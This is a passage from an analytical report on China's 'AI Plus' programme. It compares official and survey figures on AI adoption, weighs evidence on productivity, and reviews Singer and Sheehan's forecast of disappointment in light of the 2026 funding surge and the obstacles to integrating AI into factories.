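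At another NDRC briefing, on 3 November, the official Wang Ruomeng said AI was moving from separate pilot projects to coordinated use across research, production and distribution. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the agency will keep building pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, where companies can share computing power, models and data. More than 30 such bases already existed in July.

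AI Plus is hard to dismiss as only a slogan after fifteen months in which the leadership has kept it on the agenda and ministries have given it staff time and some money. But all four readings of Beijing's priorities predict this follow-through. Even the concealment reading does, because a cover story would have to be a working programme to convince anyone.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that tracks internet use, estimates that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, a penetration rate of over 50% (Xinhua, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*, 2026). The two figures are consistent only if the rate is a share of the whole population, about 1.4 billion people.

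Most of this use is light. About 76% of users ask AI questions, 47.8% use it for pictures or video, and 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to 人民日报's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). If the 32.5% share holds for all 700 million users, about 230 million people use AI for such office work. Use of AI office tools more than doubled in a year, according to 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026).

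The official figures for factories differ so much that they must measure different things. MIIT's chief engineer said in July that over 30% of larger manufacturers (those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan) were applying AI technology, according to 第一财经's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Wang Ruomeng had said that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries was above 80%, as IT之家's *国家发改委：预计今年AI手机、AI电脑销量将首超非AI产品* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *人工智能激活力 “新”意盎然促发展* (2026) gives both numbers without explaining the difference. The NDRC may have counted companies that use any AI at all, or covered only a few advanced industries.

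A state research centre for industrial information security found AI in 34.2% of the key manufacturing tasks it tracks, 5.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. But only 10.6% of larger manufacturers were using large models to change how they do business, according to 马 and 汪 (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*. A camera that finds scratches on metal parts would presumably count towards only the first figure, and factories were using such cameras long before ChatGPT.

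Consultancies and recruiters report much higher rates. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) cites a KPMG study in which 81% of Chinese companies had AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% worldwide. It also cites a survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin, Peking University and others, in which nearly all the professionals used AI every week. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) describes a report for which Deloitte China and a University of Hong Kong research centre surveyed 205 executives, most of them responsible for strategy.

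| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China Internet Network Information Center, in Xinhua | People using generative AI | Over 50% |
| MIIT, in 第一财经 | Larger manufacturers applying AI technology | Over 30% |
| State research centre, in 马 and 汪 | Key manufacturing tasks that use AI | 34.2% |
| State research centre, in 马 and 汪 | Larger manufacturers changing their business with large models | 10.6% |
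| NDRC, in IT之家 | "Overall penetration" in key industries | Over 80% |
| KPMG, in Xinhua | Surveyed companies with AI agents in technology departments | 81% |
| Zhaopin and universities, in Xinhua | Surveyed professionals using AI at least weekly | 97.5% |
| Deloitte China and University of Hong Kong, in Yicai Global | Surveyed executives whose companies had put AI into production | 64% |

The surveys probably overstate AI use in the wider economy. The recruitment site's respondents are mostly office workers, and technology departments probably adopt agents before other departments do. KPMG presumably chose its companies in a similar way everywhere, so its comparison with other countries is more useful. That comparison suggests that large Chinese firms are at least keeping up with foreign ones.

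The NDRC's most quoted figure is its count of advanced-level smart factories. Wang said in November that China had built more than 10,000 of them, and that companies widely use AI there for quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis. "Advanced" is the second-lowest of four grades. In August, China had more than 56,000 basic, over 9,000 advanced, over 500 excellent and 15 leading factories. The grades cover digital production in general, so the total does not show how much these plants use AI or how many of them use large models.

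### Which figures count towards 70 percent

The State Council's target for 2027 is a penetration rate of over 70% for smart terminals, agents and similar applications. The figures for devices and individual users match this wording most closely, and by those figures the target is within reach.

In mid-2026, about 50% of people used generative AI, 20 points short of the 70% target with 18 months left to reach it. The NDRC said companies shipped over 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices in 2025. It expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026.

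AI phones make up a larger share of sales than of phones in use, because people keep old phones for years. For example, if a different third of phone owners buy a new phone each year, and AI models make up 40% of sales in 2025, 55% in 2026 and 80% in 2027, then everyone will have replaced their phone once by the end of 2027. The share of AI phones in use would be the average of the three years, about 58%. If officials measured adoption by 2027 sales instead, the rate would be 80%.

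The data on agents are thinner. In the Zhaopin survey, 59.7% of employers had used "digital employees" to some extent, but only 13.4% had added them to the formal headcount and set performance targets for them. Either figure might count as the adoption rate. If officials instead used the share of larger manufacturers that have changed their business with large models, it would have to rise from 10.6% to 70% in a year and a half, which is not going to happen. By the NDRC's figure for key industries, China passed 70% before July 2026.

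Beijing will therefore probably be able to announce success in 2027, but the 10.6% figure is a better indicator of whether AI has changed Chinese industry.

### Measured effects on productivity and growth

Chinese media report many examples of plants benefiting from AI. At a glass-fibre factory in Zibo, Shandong, managers use the company's own model to adjust energy use and production settings. The company says this has cut energy use by 9% and production costs by 14%, and raised output per working hour by 13%. In the Daqing oilfield, automated systems have replaced 82.3% of manual inspections. China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications operator, says a virtual copy of a production line helped one leading manufacturer cut the cost of trial and error by 30%, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能扎根千行百业* (2026).

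These gains are plausible and, at Zibo, large. But newspapers choose successful plants to report on, the companies measure their own results, and new AI often arrives together with new machinery, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from AI. The sums can also be small relative to the company's size. At Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker, an AI furnace controller that manages steelmaking from the mixing of raw materials to the removal of slag brings in tens of millions of yuan a year.

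In the Deloitte survey, 49% of the 205 executives said that returns on AI had fallen short of expectations. Companies mostly expected a return of 10 to 25%, but the actual return was more often below 10%. Many were unsure of the figure because 60% had no systematic way to measure the value of their AI projects. Pascal Hua, who leads Deloitte's consulting business in China, said that many firms had added AI to their existing procedures without changing them, in which case AI saves some time but does little else.

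Executives are still interested in AI. The share of companies with AI in production rose from 56% to 64% in a year. In a separate Accenture survey of 200 executives, 57% of firms planned to put new budget into AI, according to Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (2026). Low early returns are common with general-purpose technologies because companies have to reorganise before they benefit. But returns would also be low if the technology did not suit the work, and one year of survey data can't show which explanation is right.

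National figures are of limited help in measuring AI adoption. Official media credit "new drivers" with over 40% of China's growth in the first half of 2026, but these include high-end manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services, so AI is only one part. The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, but this figure measures the industry that supplies AI, not the benefits to the hospitals, farms and factories that AI Plus is supposed to help by getting them to use it.

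According to China Daily, Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, the Development Research Center, said that AI's contribution to growth would depend in the short term on investment in computing infrastructure. In other words, AI is for now raising GDP largely because companies are building data centres. A data centre adds to GDP when it is built, even if its customers later get nothing useful from it, so this growth is not yet evidence that the strategy of spreading AI through the economy is working.

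### Why Singer and Sheehan expected disappointment

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment predicted in September 2025 that AI Plus would fall short. They compared it with its 2015 predecessor, Internet Plus, and argued that the conditions behind that program's success no longer existed.

According to Singer, investors set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year in China in the mid-2010s. Private investors backed promising companies in the coastal cities, state funds spread money inland, and local governments competed to attract the industry. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Its economy grew by more than 6% a year until the pandemic.

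Sheehan, who was working in China as a journalist for part of that time, also thinks Internet Plus had a real effect. Millions of restaurants, nail salons and drivers could join a platform such as WeChat, Meituan or Didi and start taking orders and payments almost at once. Local governments used WeChat to offer public services that had previously required waiting in long queues.

The growth figures don't support the comparison very well. China's annual economic growth slowed while the programme was running, from more than 7% before Internet Plus to about 6% in 2019. The jump in AI funding came two years after Internet Plus, in the year of the national AI plan. Sheehan himself increasingly suspects that the technology boom of the 2010s was as much a product of China's wider economic boom as a cause of it. If that is right, Internet Plus is weak evidence that such programmes work, even in a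 strong economy.

Their case that AI Plus will disappoint has three parts:

- **Scarce private capital.** Sheehan cites the data provider ITjuzi, which recorded 974 investments in Chinese AI companies worth about $25 billion in 2021, but only 510 worth $8.6 billion in 2024. By early September 2025 the total for that year was $5.7 billion, against roughly $100 billion in the rest of the world. Singer reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025.
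- **Indebted local governments.** Land sales, which financed much local spending during the housing boom, have collapsed. Sheehan cites Rhodium Group figures in which fiscal revenue falls from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Some local governments had stopped paying staff and contractors on time.
- **Hard integration.** Fitting AI into a hospital or production line takes skilled staff and years of development. Start-ups that could do the work lacked funding, and state-owned companies, which the Party can most easily direct, are not known for technical agility.

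Sheehan adds that money alone would not solve the first problem, because many investors no longer trusted the government enough to follow its lead. Officials had treated technology companies erratically between 2018 and 2023, including through a long crackdown on the largest platforms.

He then argues the other side. The shortage of public money is milder in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where AI companies are strongest, and those places could prove the business case for AI before private firms spread it elsewhere. Investors had been holding back because of the crackdown, the pandemic lockdowns and slow approval of AI models, and a clear signal from China's leaders might persuade them to invest. Rising share prices would also help by making it easier for investors to sell their stakes. China has an advantage in integration too, because no other country has so many factories so close to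 its robotics companies.

Sheehan set out both cases and leaned towards the bearish one. He thinks such documents have most of their effect in about two years. If China does spread AI widely over five to ten years, he thinks the causes will be economic recovery, cheaper technology and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

### What changed in 2026

The funding argument is now much weaker. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports that ITjuzi, the data provider Sheehan used, recorded more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) of AI funding in the first half of 2026. That was more than in all of 2025, about five times the total for 2024, and nearly twice that for 2021, the previous peak. ITjuzi may have defined the AI sector more broadly than in Sheehan's chart, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

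Investors no longer seem reluctant. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital said at a conference that companies now quote investors different prices depending on whether they sign within three days, a week or a month. Several other investors there admitted that there was a bubble and called it healthy.

Sheehan's bullish prediction about private capital therefore came true sooner than he expected. It is less clear that AI Plus caused this. None of the investors quoted by Yicai Global mentions it, and Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, attributes the boom to pressure from the United States. Chinese models had also improved greatly by then, which would have attracted money under any policy.

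Much of the money also went to companies that build models and robots. DeepSeek alone raised $7.4 billion, by Dina's account. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October it was seeking at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. The second figure may include the first, since one report described a doubling of the round. Singer, however, was worried about the supply of patient investors who would support a company for years while it made AI work in hospitals. Such investors may still be scarce despite the boom. Cong says he plans his exit when he makes an investment and assumes that he may have to sell any early-stage company because so few manage to list their shares.

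The evidence gives less reason to revise the argument about local governments. The HBS AI Institute's April 2026 summary of Chen and Rithmire's research still lists fiscal strain among China's constraints and describes deployment as concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. That concentration fits Sheehan's prediction that rich places would lead. The data do not yet show the next step in his bullish case, in which private firms bring AI to poorer provinces.

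### What holds factories back

The argument about integration has held up best, and Yang Chao, a government researcher, made a version of it in November. He said that strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost hinder large-scale AI use in manufacturing more than the limits of large models do.

A model that works well enough for office tasks can be too unreliable for a factory. If an assistant makes one mistake in every 100 meeting summaries, a colleague will probably notice and correct it. An inspection system with the same error rate, checking 10,000 brake parts a day, would misjudge about 100 of them. The factory could hire people to check the system's decisions, but that would use up much of the saving. A system trained to inspect brake parts may also need new data and tests before it can inspect door handles, and a small manufacturer can't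 spread that cost over many production lines.

Better frontier models could ease some of the obstacles that Yang separates from the models themselves. They might need fewer examples of door handles and make fewer mistakes. But no general model can supply records that a factory never kept, or connect to a thirty-year-old machine that has no sensors.

A planner who accepts Yang's diagnosis would treat shared datasets, pilot bases and cheaper computing as more urgent than closing a three-month gap with American models. The NDRC is building these things, and it would have reason to whether its officials expected AGI in 2030 or never. A government can also be right about AGI and still misjudge how long it takes to change a brake factory, so even a clear failure of AI Plus would not show what those officials expected.
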